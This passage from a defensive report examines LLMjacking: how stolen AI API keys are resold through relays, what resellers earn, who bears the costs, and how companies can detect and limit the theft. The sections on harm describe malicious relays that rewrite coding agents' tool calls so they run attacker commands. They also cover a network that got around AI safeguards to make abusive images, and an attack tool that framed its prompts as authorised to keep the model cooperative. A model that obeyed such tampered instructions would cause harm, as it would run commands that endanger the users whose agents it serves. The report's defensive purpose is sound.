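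Of the 62 services whose terms Hou and colleagues could read, 58 explicitly prohibited at least one of these practices, such as automated access or account sharing. Hou and colleagues also mention people who get trials with invalid payment methods, so the provider is never paid for the inference it supplies.

As with farmed trials, the cost of free chats and bad payments usually falls on the AI or cloud provider, or on the business whose chatbot strangers are using, rather than on another customer. Stolen keys can be in the same pool as these other sources of access, so one buyer may use both.

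### Who buys, and why

Price is the simplest reason to buy stolen access. Subscriptions to the newest versions of ChatGPT and Claude can cost one person up to $200 a month, and running a coding agent all day through an API can cost much more. Google calls the cost of premium models and computing "one of the primary barriers" for attackers who want to use AI. Many students and programmers face the same barrier. Kirk points out that the sellers' sites look professional enough that some buyers may not realise they are breaking the provider's terms.

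Some buyers of stolen access couldn't get accounts of their own. Sysdig reported in 2024 that buyers included people a provider had banned and people in sanctioned countries. A relay works for them because the provider sees only the account holder's credential. Banning someone does little if they can buy access through another person's account the same day.

Users in China can't reach ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini directly, because either China blocks the service or the provider doesn't offer it there. Okta considers it highly probable that people in China are getting round these restrictions, and cites sign-up attempts with addresses from Chinese email services such as qq.com. But the addresses were used by the people farming trials and don't establish where their customers live, and many of the attempts came from networks in Lebanon, Indonesia and Thailand. Still, the restrictions would give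 people in China a reason to buy resold access even if official prices fell.

### What a reseller might earn

No seller has published its accounts, so any profit figure depends on guesses. Take an imaginary seller who charges Jet Night's $60 a month and has 1,000 customers. Assume that the average customer uses inference worth $200 a month at the provider's list price, and that servers, payment fees and advertising cost $6,000. The seller takes in $60,000 a month. What is left depends on how the seller gets $200,000 worth of inference:

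| Source of the inference (all costs assumed) | Monthly cost | Left for the seller |
|---|---|---|
| Bought from the provider at list price | $200,000 | Loss of $146,000 |
| Lawful $200 subscriptions, each shared by five customers | $40,000 | $14,000 |
| Stolen keys, bought for a tenth of the inference they yield | $20,000 | $34,000 |

With stolen keys, the victims lose $200,000, while the thieves receive $20,000 and the seller keeps $34,000, or 57 percent of revenue. The price paid to the thieves, a tenth of the victims' loss, may well be too high, since some sellers offer the public access at 97 percent off and must pay less than that themselves. The seller's profit depends more on how much customers use. If they use an average of $540 worth of access a month each, the seller only breaks even, which is a real risk with an unlimited plan.

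Google believes that Jet Night can make money only with stolen keys, because its price is so far below that of a lawful subscription. The low price alone doesn't prove this, as the second row shows. Sharing subscriptions usually breaks the provider's terms, but it could cover the costs if a $200 subscription really allows $1,000 worth of use. Farmed credits might also cover them.

The amount of use is stronger evidence for Google's view. Jet Night's supplier ran up nearly $1 million of use at one victim in less than eight hours, equal to about 16,000 of Jet Night's monthly fees. Few sellers could afford to offer unlimited use at that price unless the inference cost them almost nothing. Google also had direct evidence because it had traced stolen keys to the service.

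The same figures show that the number of calls is a poor guide to the loss. Jet Night's supplier cost the victim almost $2 a call, about what a coding agent might spend sending a very large body of code to one of the most expensive models each time. The victims in Wiz's case had more calls but a much smaller bill. Wiz valued the use of its two keys at more than $100,000 in total, or about six cents per successful call.

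### Mining and private use

Long before LLMs, thieves made money from hijacked cloud accounts by mining cryptocurrency on them. The Hacker News' *TRIPLESTRENGTH Hits Cloud for Cryptojacking, On-Premises Systems for Ransomware* (2025) describes a group, which Google calls TRIPLESTRENGTH, that did this with stolen logins. Later in its campaign, the group used highly privileged accounts to add its own accounts as billing contacts, then set up large amounts of computing for mining. It also advertised access to compromised servers, so selling access isn't new either.

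A thief who mines cryptocurrency needs no customers. The thief starts the machines, joins a mining pool (a group of miners who combine their computing and share the proceeds) and collects a payment. A reseller has to advertise, answer complaints and keep the service running, but can turn a large quota into money much faster. Infosecurity Magazine quotes Google as contrasting the "gradual resource consumption" of mining with LLMjacking, which runs up large charges within hours. Google expects criminals to move from mining to LLMjacking. This seems likely while buyers are plentiful, although a thief who wants a less noticeable income over many months may still prefer mining.

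Some thieves use the access themselves instead of selling it. Google suspects that a Chinese espionage group, UNC6508, installed a downloadable model inside cloud systems it had already broken into, according to eSecurity Planet's *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks*. The group could then run the model on the victim's computers without sending requests to an outside provider. Such a thief may care more about secrecy than about the amount of use.

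ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度* describes a more ambitious case from Mandiant's investigations. The intruder got in with a GitHub token that a developer had accidentally exposed, switched on Google's Gemini Enterprise service and set up an internet-accessible gateway. The intruder then built a system that searched the victim's data, asked Google for a higher GPU quota, and kept several large machines running at the victim's expense. Much of that cost would appear on the bill as machine rental, so someone monitoring only token counts would miss it.

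## Who is harmed when stolen access is resold

When a reseller's customers use the coffee company's stolen key, the company pays for it. The provider, those customers and people who have never dealt with any of them can also be harmed, but they may never learn of the theft because only the company gets a bill.

### How high the bill can go

An account's quota limits the bill a thief can run up in a day. The maximum is the tokens allowed per minute, times the price per token, times the 1,440 minutes in a day, times the number of regions where the account has that quota.

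In May 2024 Sysdig did this sum for Claude 2 on Amazon's Bedrock service, where an account could use 500,000 tokens a minute. Input cost $8 per million tokens and output cost $24. Sysdig used the average, $16, which assumes that the thief buys as much output as input. That comes to $8 a minute and $11,520 a day, or $46,080 across four regions. Current prices and quotas give higher figures:

| Model and account | Tokens per minute | Price per million | Regions | Most a thief can spend in a day |
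|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 on Bedrock, 2024 | 500,000 | $16 on average | 4 | $46,080 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Bedrock, 2026, input only | 5 million | $3 | 4 | $86,400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 bought from Anthropic on the Scale tier, 2026 | 10 million input, 2 million output | $4 input, $20 output | 1 | $115,200 |

Input for Sonnet 4.5 costs less than half as much as it did for Claude 2, but the quota is ten times as large, so the maximum daily cost has nearly doubled. The Sonnet 4.5 figure may be too low because it leaves out output, which costs more per token.

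The thief who supplied Jet Night ran up nearly $1 million in under eight hours, about 25 times what the Opus quota allows in that time. A thief can exceed one model's quota by running several models at once, each with its own quota, and large customers may have higher quotas than the published ones.

A limit on text tokens also doesn't restrict models that make video. The Register's *Google users fight for refunds as unauthorized API usage bills soar* describes a customer named Danan whose credit card was charged $10,138, almost all of it for generated video and images, which his product doesn't use. While he looked for the cause, another $5,000 in charges appeared in five minutes. Charges may reach the billing page in batches, so the rate of spending may have been lower than that.

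### What the account holder notices

A small account can suffer a loss far larger than its normal spending. Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026) reports that a small company in Mexico, which usually spent about $180 a month on AI, was billed $82,314 for roughly two days in February.

The owner may find out about the theft late. In *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini* (2026), a member of the family that runs a Brazilian tire shop describes a theft that cost about $14,000. Google's automated warning came two hours after the attack, and the billing data took ten hours to appear. A thief running Opus 5.5 at full speed would spend $48,000 in ten hours. Spending limits may not protect the owner during this delay, since Danan says he had set caps before his card was charged.

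A thief who runs up only small charges may never be noticed. Crystal Morin of Sysdig told IT Brew that an attacker using two billion tokens a day may cause a visible spike, while one who doesn't automate heavy use might "fly under the radar" (*What is LLMjacking, and why should IT pros care?*). An extra $10 a day on the coffee company's key would add $300 to a monthly bill of $1,200 to $2,300, and the company could mistake the increase for a busy month.

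A thief who uses up the quota is easier to notice, because the company's support assistant starts returning errors.

A company whose key is stolen could also look like the offender. The provider sees the company's credential on every request, including those from buyers who want forbidden content or live in countries where the provider doesn't sell. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study of resold access, notes OpenAI's warning that using or reselling its API from unsupported countries can lead to suspension. The company might have to explain to the provider why its key was used there.

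The company's other losses depend on the credential. A thief with a model API key may be able to read files the company has stored with the provider. A cloud identity with broad permissions can expose customer records and source code, and those losses continue after the company has replaced the key and paid the bill. In one Mandiant investigation, the intruder used the victim's own AI service to search the victim's data.

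### Who ends up paying

The account holder is billed first, but whether they end up paying depends on the contract and on whether the provider waives the charge. The Mexican company had asked Google for relief but had received none by 5 March, when Tech Newsday published its report. Google told Danan it had found no evidence of fraud and refused him a refund. The tire shop's family asked for a full refund and, as a precaution, also disputed the charge with their bank.

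All three are Google customers who complained publicly. People who get a quick refund have less reason to complain, so these cases show that a refund is uncertain but not how often Google refuses one.

These cases also raise the question of who was at fault. A provider can reasonably expect a customer to keep an AI key secret, but Danan says he was following Google's advice when he exposed his key, because it was for Google Maps. The tire shop's account attributes the attack to the same flaw, that a Maps key could gain access to Gemini without any warning to its owner. If that is right, the customers published keys that were harmless until Google gave them that access. Google was due to start fully enforcing restrictions on such keys on 19 June, nine days after the attack on the tire shop. A company whose developer pasted an AI key into public code would have a weaker case.

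The coffee company should therefore check, before any theft, whether its contract makes it liable for unauthorised use. It should also ask its insurer whether it is covered, because a cyber policy written for stolen data and damaged systems might not cover a large bill for a service that worked normally.

### What the provider loses

Theft can increase a provider's revenue. In the earlier example of a reseller with 1,000 customers, thieves used $200,000 worth of inference a month, and the provider would receive the full amount if the victims paid. The provider loses money when it waives a bill, when a victim can't pay, or when the thieves used free credits. Its loss is then the cost of the computing, which is presumably less than the list price.

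The provider also loses sales to people who would otherwise have bought their own access, but nobody knows how many. A customer who pays Jet Night $60 a month for unlimited use might not pay $200 for the same thing, so counting all resold use as lost sales would exaggerate the loss.

A provider also loses control over who uses its models. In 2024, Sysdig found Russian-language prompts about a student's chatbot project in the records of a stolen AWS account. Names in the prompts pointed to a Russian university. Amazon had restricted its services in Russia, and Sysdig believes the student got around the restriction through a bot hosted abroad. This use was harmless in itself, but a banned person could have gained access the same way.

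Resale also makes it harder to trace a request to a person. For *Your Agent Is Mine* (2026), Liu, Shou and colleagues deliberately leaked one of their own OpenAI keys, and strangers used it to generate 100 million tokens. According to Blake Crosley's analysis of the study, *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), they leaked the key in Chinese forums and chat groups that relay operators visit. The provider's logs couldn't always distinguish a relay operator from an unrelated stranger or from someone further along a chain of relays. Crosley repeats the study's example of a four-link chain, in which a reseller on the Taobao marketplace buys from an aggregator, which buys from a lawful router, which sends the request to the company running the model. If that company investigates, it may be able to trace the request only as far as the router.

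Relays might also help Chinese developers copy American models by supplying the models' answers as training data. As Xie and colleagues explain, every request and answer exists in plain text inside the relay while it handles them. An operator could therefore save these exchanges and use or sell them as training examples. MITRE lists copying models among the uses of resold access.

Most of the relay traffic that researchers have seen looks like ordinary use rather than attempts to copy a model. About 95 percent of the prompts in Sysdig's 2024 records were role play, and much of the traffic that Liu and colleagues observed came from people writing software. Relays can be a bad source of training data because they don't always deliver the model they sell. At two of the services that Zhang and colleagues tested, the answers sold as GPT-5 most resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small Chinese model,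 so a developer who trained on them might copy a weaker model by mistake. Copying a model through relays is plausible, but its scale depends on how many exchanges operators save and who trains on them, and this evidence measures neither.

### What the buyers get

Buyers pay less but have little idea what they are buying. Many use a shadow API, a relay sold to the public that doesn't disclose where its model access comes from. Three groups of researchers bought or signed up for access and tested it, but none could tell whether a relay's accounts were stolen. The most recent of these studies is *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026).

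| Study | Services tested | What the researchers checked |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 3 shadow APIs, with 8 models each | Which model seemed to answer, and how well |
| Liu and colleagues | 28 paid and 400 free relays | Whether relays altered tool calls or led to the misuse of credentials |
| Wu and colleagues | 20 relays, half of them cheaper than the official API | Accuracy, obedience to tool settings, and billed tokens |

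Buyers of resold access may not get the model they paid for. Zhang and colleagues searched the code published with AI research papers and found 17 shadow APIs, which researchers had used in 187 papers. Individuals who disclosed little about themselves ran 15 of the services, and four had closed by the time the study was written. The team tested 24 endpoints, each being one model at one service, by asking set questions and comparing the answers with those of known models. Eleven endpoints (45.83 percent) matched a different model from the one advertised.

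Four of the 11 endpoints that failed the test matched a newer or larger model than the one advertised, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash in place of 2.0 Flash, while one service's GPT-4o-mini resembled a small free model. The method seems better at detecting a mismatch than at identifying the replacement. On endpoints the team controlled, it wrongly flagged an endpoint serving the advertised model in 3 percent of trials, which would account for fewer than one of the 11 failures. But the two endpoints that resembled GLM-4-9B scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5 on a hard mathematics exam, which is too close for so small a model.

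A correct match doesn't guarantee good answers either. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched at all three services, but it answered only about 37 percent of medical exam questions correctly through them, against 84 percent through Google's own API. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the sellers turned off or reduced the model's reasoning to save money. A student who used such a service for her thesis would blame Gemini for the errors, which would also harm Google's reputation. The tests took place in late 2025 and covered three of the 17 services, so they don't show how common these faults are across the market.

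Some relays attack their users. Liu and colleagues ran a coding agent through each relay in a sealed-off environment and executed every tool call that came back. Nine of the 428 relays, one paid and eight free, rewrote a tool call so that the agent would run an attacker's command or install an attacker's software. The team also planted AWS credentials that nobody had a legitimate reason to use, and someone used them after 17 of the free relays had handled them. Another relay emptied a cryptocurrency wallet the team had set up as bait.

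About 2 percent of relays in the sample tampered with tool calls during testing, but others may have had triggers that the tests didn't set off. Crosley explains that one relay began tampering only after it had handled 50 requests, while another targeted only agents that ran commands without asking and were working in one of two programming languages. Most of the sample came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, so the figure is weak evidence about gateways that companies run for themselves.

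When a relay tampers with replies, the buyer's software is unlikely to stop it. In *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) used 400 malicious examples to alter replies to four popular coding agents. Without added safeguards, none of the agents blocked any of the examples. Lists of permitted commands and a second model that reviewed each reply helped, but didn't fully solve the problem.

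A buyer's traffic may also pass through relays she has never heard of. Liu and colleagues set up badly secured relays as decoys, and other operators added them to their own supply. The decoys then received strangers' traffic, including 99 credentials from 440 coding sessions. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was already set to run commands without asking. A programmer who buys cheap access can therefore expose her employer's keys, and the employer may then be billed for someone else's use.

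**Whether the service matches the price.** Wu and colleagues tested relays that sold GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. They chose questions that the official models usually got right and cheaper models usually got wrong, then asked each one five times through the relay and five times through the official API. Seven of the ten cheap relays scored significantly differently from the official API on at least one model, compared with two of the ten relays that charged the official price or more. The worst relay got 41 percent of the Opus questions right, while the official model got all of them right. The difference between the two price groups could be due to chance (p = 0.07), and the researchers didn't choose the relays at random.

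When the researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later, six relays failed again, three that had failed now passed, and two that had passed now failed. Passing once is therefore weak evidence that a relay is honest. When the researchers replaced about a quarter of Astra's answers with answers from GPT-6 Luna, a much cheaper related model, the test caught only 4 percent of the mixtures. A relay could save nearly a quarter of its costs that way and almost always go unnoticed.

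Five relays also reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did for identical requests. One Astra question came to 36 tokens at OpenAI and 4,416 at two of the relays. The extra tokens could be hidden instructions that the relay adds or a false count, and Wu and colleagues couldn't tell which. They could check charges against account balances at six relays, and confirmed that the buyer paid for the extra tokens at one of them. Paying for extra tokens can therefore cancel out a relay's lower price per token.

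Wu and colleagues found no malicious additions in 3,332 replies to programming and setup requests. This is consistent with the study by Liu and colleagues. If 2 percent of relays tamper, a sample of 20 relays would include none of them about two times in three. Wu's team also didn't run any tools or expose any credentials, and some attacks begin only when one of those things happens. Four relays did return tool calls even though the request had switched tools off. Both results are a reason for buyers to have their own software check every tool call before running it.

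### People outside the trade

Buyers can use stolen access to harm people who have no connection to the account. In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people over a network it calls Storm-2139. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) says the members collected customers' credentials from public sources, got around AI services' safeguards and resold access to the services. Some members built tools, others adapted and supplied them, and buyers used them to make images, including sexual images of celebrities without their consent.

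Microsoft's *Proposed Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that the defendants used its Azure OpenAI Service to make thousands of harmful images. It names four people, who appear to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It links three of them to versions of OAI Reverse Proxy, the program Sysdig had seen in its first LLMjacking case. The claims include computer fraud, racketeering and the circumvention of copyright protections.

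These are a plaintiff's allegations, but later events support some of them. After a court let Microsoft seize a website that the network relied on, suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another. The case is weaker evidence of how much harm the stolen access added, since people can also make such images with models they download. The harm to the people in the images is the same whoever's account paid for them. Those people would also have difficulty finding out whose account it was, because an image doesn't show which credential was used to make it.

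Microsoft's complaint should worry some buyers too. Three of the unnamed defendants are users who, Microsoft says, got unlawful access but don't appear to have made anything that broke its rules. Microsoft accuses them of knowingly using the network's tools, but a student deceived by a professional-looking website could deny doing so knowingly.

Hijacked computing can also power attacks on other companies. *LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) describes a case that Sysdig observed on 12 June. Someone found a model server open to the internet without a password and used it to run an automated hacking tool for about eight and a half hours. The tool used the model to decide what to do at each stage, from identifying a target's programs to choosing known weaknesses and trying to break in. The operator added stages during the day and returned two days later with the improved version.

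As far as Sysdig could see, no outsider was harmed. Every target was on a private network, and the applications under attack were for practice. Clark accepts that the tool might have a legitimate purpose, although using the server was still theft. The tool's instructions to the model described the work as authorised, which Clark interprets as a way to keep the model cooperative.

Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* describes an attempt to use a hijacked model server to attack a real target, which Zenity's sensors blocked. This attempt and Sysdig's case are stronger evidence that attackers can use stolen computing this way than that they have done damage with it.

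The owner of an open server would have little chance of stopping someone from using it to attack others. Clark notes that the owner would see a busier machine and an open port, but not the attack. The owner also gets no bill for tokens, and no outside provider checks the requests. If the coffee company left the server that runs its sorter open, strangers could use it to plan break-ins while the sorter kept filing complaints and refunds, perhaps a little more slowly.

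## Detecting and stopping the use of stolen access

A request sent with a stolen key looks like any other, because the key is genuine and the question is usually one a paying customer might ask. Shivam (2026), in *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills*, makes the same point about cloud logins and access tokens. The warning signs are in the pattern of use, such as a sudden rise in requests, unfamiliar models or regions, or activity outside working hours. To notice these, someone has to know what the company's normal use looks like.

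That is easy at the coffee company, where one server calls one model all day. It is harder in a large organisation. The incident-response firm Blackpanda describes one whose engineering teams had set up hundreds of projects under a single cloud account, more than anyone could fully track. AI agents add to the difficulty because they work at night and in bursts. When analysts at the security company CrowdStrike check suspicious activity on customers' systems, agents are now the cause 2.5 times as often as people, according to its *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026).

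### Where each sign appears

A company that uses models through a cloud provider can look for signs of stolen access in four places. The audit log lists calls to the cloud service, with the time, region, identity, network address and program for each. The invocation log, if the company has turned it on, adds the prompts, answers and token counts. Usage metrics show totals minute by minute, and billing data shows the cost. AWS usually delivers audit log entries within minutes but refreshes its cost data only a few times a day. After the theft from the Brazilian tire shop, Google's billing data took ten hours to appear.

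| Sign | Where it appears | How soon | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls that list the available models or look up spending | Audit log | Minutes | A developer trying things out, or a cost-tracking tool |
| Very short or failed model requests | Errors in the audit log, token counts in the invocation log | Minutes | A monitoring tool or a bug |
| A new model, region, hour or network address | Audit log | Minutes | A new project, or a developer who is travelling |
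| An AI service switched on, or a request for a higher quota | Audit log | Minutes | A new project |
| New keys, service accounts or administrators | Audit log | Minutes | Routine administration |
| Changes to logging, alerts or spending limits | Audit log | Minutes | Cost-cutting |
| A jump in tokens | Usage metrics, invocation log | Minutes | A busy day, or an agent stuck in a loop |
| A jump in cost | Billing data, then the invoice | Hours to weeks | The same as for tokens |

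A company that buys directly from a model provider may have much less data for detecting stolen access, perhaps only its usage by API key and by model.

Most of these signs appear before the expensive use begins, and several don't involve tokens. ITmedia reports that the intruder who built an AI system inside the victim's cloud in the Mandiant case also created a service account with editing rights, exported its keys and opened the firewall. Mandiant's advice to defenders starts with watching for changes to AI accounts and services, according to Help Net Security. Infor.pl reports that Google recommends treating any unauthorised activation of an AI service as a serious security incident. Following that rule takes the coffee company almost no effort, since it switches on a new AI service perhaps once a year.

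Intruders try to make such changes look routine. Help Net Security reports that one disguised a hidden account as an internal tool for optimising bills. A reviewer who reads only the names of new accounts would miss it, so someone has to check which employee requested each one.

In the 2024 attack that Sysdig analysed, the thieves checked whether the victim had turned on the invocation log. The stated policy of OAI Reverse Proxy, the relay program involved, is not to use an AWS key with that log enabled, for the sake of "privacy". Turning on the log might therefore put off some resellers, though others need not follow the same rule. But the coffee company would then be storing its customers' messages in one more place that it has to protect.

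A thief with enough access can turn the logs off. Unit 42, the incident-response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, says attackers do this with stolen developer accounts, and also remove billing limits and disable usage alerts. Sending a copy of the logs to a separate account that the first account's administrators can't change keeps the evidence out of the thief's reach.

The program that sends a request is a weaker clue. Unit 42 has published a program signature and a list of network addresses from its investigations, but the signature belongs to the Go programming language's standard web client, which many legitimate programs use, and resellers can change addresses. Requests that don't match the company's normal usage are a better clue. Using the coffee company's server credential from a web browser, for example, would be suspicious whatever the address.

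### How quickly thieves find a leaked key

*LLMjacking in the Wild* (Cabra) describes an experiment in which the security company Entro leaked working AWS keys on GitHub, Reddit and the text-sharing site Pastebin. Attackers first tried to use a key 17 minutes after it was leaked on average, and after nine minutes in the fastest case. Entro had restricted the keys so that nobody could run a model with them.

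The visitors looked around before trying to run anything. One checked how much the account was spending, and another asked nine times which models were available. Hundreds of attempts to run various models followed. Most came from scripts, but some came from a browser, which suggests a person was making them.

These early calls are worth an alert because an application in normal use rarely makes them. The coffee company's assistant, for example, has its model's name in its settings and never needs to request a list of models. Entro's visitors did not make the standard call that identifies which account a key belongs to, and Cabra thinks they avoided it because defenders watch for it. But the intruder in CrowdStrike's May 2026 case began with that call, so it is still worth watching for.

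The experiment has limits. Cabra doesn't give the number of keys, so the average may rest on only a few, and Entro sells protection for such credentials. The experiment also covers only keys left in public places, which scripts search constantly. Heavy use can start much later than the first test, and the owners of the two keys that Wiz traced had several days to react. Companies can't count on that delay, because Unit 42 has seen attackers feed exposed credentials into a relay within minutes, and the charges came to nearly $1 million before the victim contained the theft.

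### Reading the evidence in CrowdStrike's May 2026 case

In this case the intruder had a cloud identity with a long-term access key. The intruder identified the account, then did trial runs of creating a server, which create nothing but show whether the credential has permission. Attempts to run models then failed. According to one error message, the account had not completed a required form about its intended use.

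The intruder created temporary credentials with the same permissions as the stolen identity, under a session name that made them look like an ordinary login. CrowdStrike thinks the intruder then used the provider's web console to submit the form. Sysdig had warned in 2024 that approval steps of this kind slow an attacker down but are not a security measure. Hundreds of thousands of model calls followed, including nearly 200,000 in the first two minutes, or about 1,700 a second. The provider's rate limit then took effect, and the logs contain only a few requests after that.

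CrowdStrike concluded that most of the requests probably came from a relay's customers. Each feature of the traffic has more than one possible explanation:

| Feature of the traffic | What it suggests | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,700 requests a second | Automation, or many users at once | A faulty program repeating itself |
| Inputs and outputs of widely varying length | Many unrelated tasks | A company with many applications |
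| Many models and regions | Users choosing models for themselves | A team comparing models |
| Many different errors about invalid requests | Software that people wrote for other services | Careless programming |
| Tiny requests to one large model in one region | A relay checking that the service still works | An ordinary monitoring tool |

A faulty program would explain the speed but would probably send similar requests to one model. A team comparing models would explain the variety but not the speed. Resale explains all five features, and the steps before the flood of requests rule out an innocent cause, since an employee with a legitimate need would have no reason to disguise a session. CrowdStrike still reasonably describes the relay and the motive as "likely", since it reports no link to a particular reseller.

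The log contained at least four warning signs before the flood: the trial runs, the failed model calls, the new session with administrator rights and the form. CrowdStrike doesn't report how much time passed between them, so it isn't clear whether a person could have reacted. An automatic rule might have blocked the session.

The case is weaker evidence about cost because CrowdStrike gives no final bill and providers don't normally charge for requests they reject. 200,000 successful calls would cost $12,000 at six cents per call, the rate for Wiz's two keys, or $400,000 at $2 per call, the rate for Jet Night's supplier. The reseller probably moved its customers to other keys once the rate limit took effect, which would explain why so few requests came afterwards.

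CrowdStrike's figures are poor evidence that many attackers inflate bills out of spite. CrowdStrike reports that cost harvesting was the most common technique it observed for harming AI systems, although MITRE labels the technique as one that researchers have only shown to be possible. CrowdStrike's example is the May theft, where the intruder apparently wanted to sell access and the bill was a side effect.

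### Protecting the credential

The simplest measure is to keep keys out of program code by having the program fetch its key from a protected store when it runs. Many developers don't do this. GitGuardian, a company that searches code for passwords and keys, emails developers when it finds one in public code. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counted 1,275,105 leaked secrets for AI services in 2025, 81 percent more than the year before. Developers published about 43 percent more code changes that year, so leaks per change rose by about a quarter. Some of that rise probably comes from more developers having an AI key to leak. The count doesn't show how many of the keys thieves used.

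Scanning code for keys can stop some leaks before they happen. GitHub's Push Protection blocks an upload if it recognises a key, but GitGuardian found that keys from newer AI vendors are much more likely to get through. Private code needs scanning as well. According to a summary by the developer news site daily.dev, GitGuardian found that internal code collections are six times as likely as public ones to contain a key, and intruders who get into a company search them.

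A scan is useful only if someone then cancels the key. The same summary reports that owners had still not revoked 64 percent of the valid secrets leaked in 2022. Scanning also does nothing about keys stolen in other ways. In March 2026 a criminal group tampered with an add-on that runs the security scanner Trivy in automated software builds, and stole credentials from companies that used the add-on. CrowdStrike saw intruders use credentials from such thefts in victims' cloud accounts within hours.

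Short-lived credentials would have stopped the thieves in both of Wiz's cases, because a 12-hour key would have expired days before the heavy use began. They do much less against a fast thief. Jet Night's supplier needed less than eight hours, so a new 12-hour key would have lasted through the whole theft. The main drawback is the engineering work needed for software to request new keys without interruption. Google Cloud urges customers to move to keyless authentication, according to IT Brief New Zealand. With this method, a program proves its identity from where it runs, so there is no stored key to steal, though an intruder who takes over the machine can still obtain credentials from it.

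The next measure is to give each credential only the permissions it needs. Infor.pl reports that Google advises blocking AI services for accounts that don't need them and giving each model and environment its own key, so that the key for a simple tool doesn't open the most expensive models. A key limited to GPT-6 Luna is worth a hundredth as much per token to a thief as one that also runs GPT-6 Astra. At the coffee company, the first step is to stop the web server's identity from running models. Limiting permissions doesn't help when someone steals an administrator's account, so Google also recommends login checks that resist phishing, such as a physical security key. Permissions also need regular upkeep, because people add them in a hurry and rarely remove them.

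The most direct way to prevent resale is to restrict a key to the company's own network addresses. Unit 42 notes that this keeps a stolen key from working in a relay, because the relay sends its requests from somewhere else. The coffee company's assistant runs on one server, so the company could set this up in an afternoon if its provider offers the option. The restriction is awkward for developers who work from home and for software whose address changes. It also fails if the intruder operates inside the victim's cloud, as the intruder behind the D1337-KAIROS relays did.

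### What an alert saves and what a cap saves

When prevention fails, the loss depends on how quickly the thief is stopped. Jet Night's supplier spent about $125,000 an hour, which is far from typical. Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* quotes Google on incidents with charges above $100,000 in a day, or about $4,200 an hour. The table's figures are based on the assumption that both thieves spend at a steady rate and that the faster one stops after eight hours, when the total reaches $1 million.

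| What stops the thief | Loss at $125,000 an hour | Loss at $100,000 a day |
|---|---|---|
| Alert after 5 minutes, immediate revocation | $10,400 | $350 |
| Alert after 5 minutes, revocation half an hour later | $72,900 | $2,400 |
| Alert after an hour, immediate revocation | $125,000 | $4,200 |
| Alert after a day | $1,000,000 | $100,000 |
| Cap of $5,000, with up-to-date spending figures | $5,000 | $5,000 |
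| Cap of $5,000, with figures ten hours old | $1,000,000 | $46,700 |

Against the faster thief, an alert after five minutes saves about $990,000 if someone acts on it at once, and one after an hour saves $875,000. If someone then takes half an hour to wake up and find the right account, that delay costs six times as much as the first five minutes. A spending cap works even when no one is awake. Against the slower thief, a prompt alert saves more than the cap, because the thief needs more than an hour to reach the $5,000 cap.

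As the last row shows, a thief can go far past a cap if the provider enforces it using late cost data. This may have happened to the Google customer who was charged for generated videos despite his caps. Before relying on a cap, a company should find out whether the provider stops requests at the limit or only sends an email. Token counts are better than cost for alerts because they arrive within minutes.

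A spending cap can also cause an outage. Suppose the coffee company sets a monthly limit of $3,000 and a thief gets the key on the tenth day of a busy month, when the company has spent about $770. At full speed, the thief can use up the remaining $2,230 in 28 minutes, and the support assistant then stops working until the company raises the limit or the month ends. This is still a much smaller loss than the $200,000 possible without the cap. If the provider offers daily limits, one of $150, about twice the normal day's spending, would reduce both the loss and the outage.

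A limit has to be enforced where the thief can't avoid it. If the coffee company counted spending in its own software, a thief who called the provider directly with the stolen key would avoid the limit. An AI gateway, which Unit 42 recommends, helps if it holds the only copy of the provider's key and gives each program a separate credential that works only at the gateway. That also makes the gateway a more attractive target. A thief with a privileged cloud account can also remove limits or, as TechRadar reported, create a new service account whenever one reaches its rate limit. It is safer to set the limit on the whole cloud project and allow very few people to change it.

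### Theft spread over many keys

Resellers know that large bills attract attention. Dark Reading's *LLM Hijackers Quickly Incorporate DeepSeek API Keys* explains that relay developers spread usage across dozens or even hundreds of credentials so that each victim pays only a little. Sysdig found one relay with 55 DeepSeek keys.

The imaginary reseller from earlier has 1,000 customers, who use $200,000 worth of inference a month. Its pool of keys includes one from the coffee company, which normally spends about $77 a day and has set an alert for any day when spending doubles.

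| Keys in the pool | Extra charge per key per day | Coffee company's daily total | Does the alert go off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $6,667 | $6,744 | Yes |
| 55 | $121 | $198 | Yes |
| 500 | $13 | $90 | No |

The reseller sells the same amount of inference in all three rows. With 500 keys, the coffee company's spending rises by 17 percent, which looks like a busy day. Theft stands out less when the victim's normal bill is larger, so a reseller who can tell which accounts spend the most has a reason to send more traffic through them. This may be why one of Entro's visitors looked up the account's spending.

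A more sensitive alert doesn't solve the problem. If the company's daily spending typically varies by about 15 percent either way, an alert at $90 would go off on roughly one in eight days when no theft had occurred. After a few weeks of false alarms, whoever receives them would stop checking them.

Comparing spending over a longer period makes the theft easier to detect. Over 30 days the theft adds $400, while random daily variation would normally shift the monthly total by only about $60. A sales promotion could also add $400, so the company should compare the bill with its own records. At just under four cents per warranty question, $400 would pay for about 10,500 questions. If the company's software has no record of answering them, either each answer has become more expensive or someone else is using the key. This check is slow to reveal theft, but it takes an hour a month and works however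 thinly the reseller spreads the traffic.

Some signs of stolen access don't depend on the volume of requests. Even one request from an unknown address is suspicious, and a network restriction would block it. Tiny test requests are harder to notice because thieves design them to avoid attention. Help Net Security reports that one group tested keys from GitHub with requests too small to set off the victims' alerts. A company would find these only by searching its logs for very short requests or requests from unfamiliar places.

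### Revoking the key

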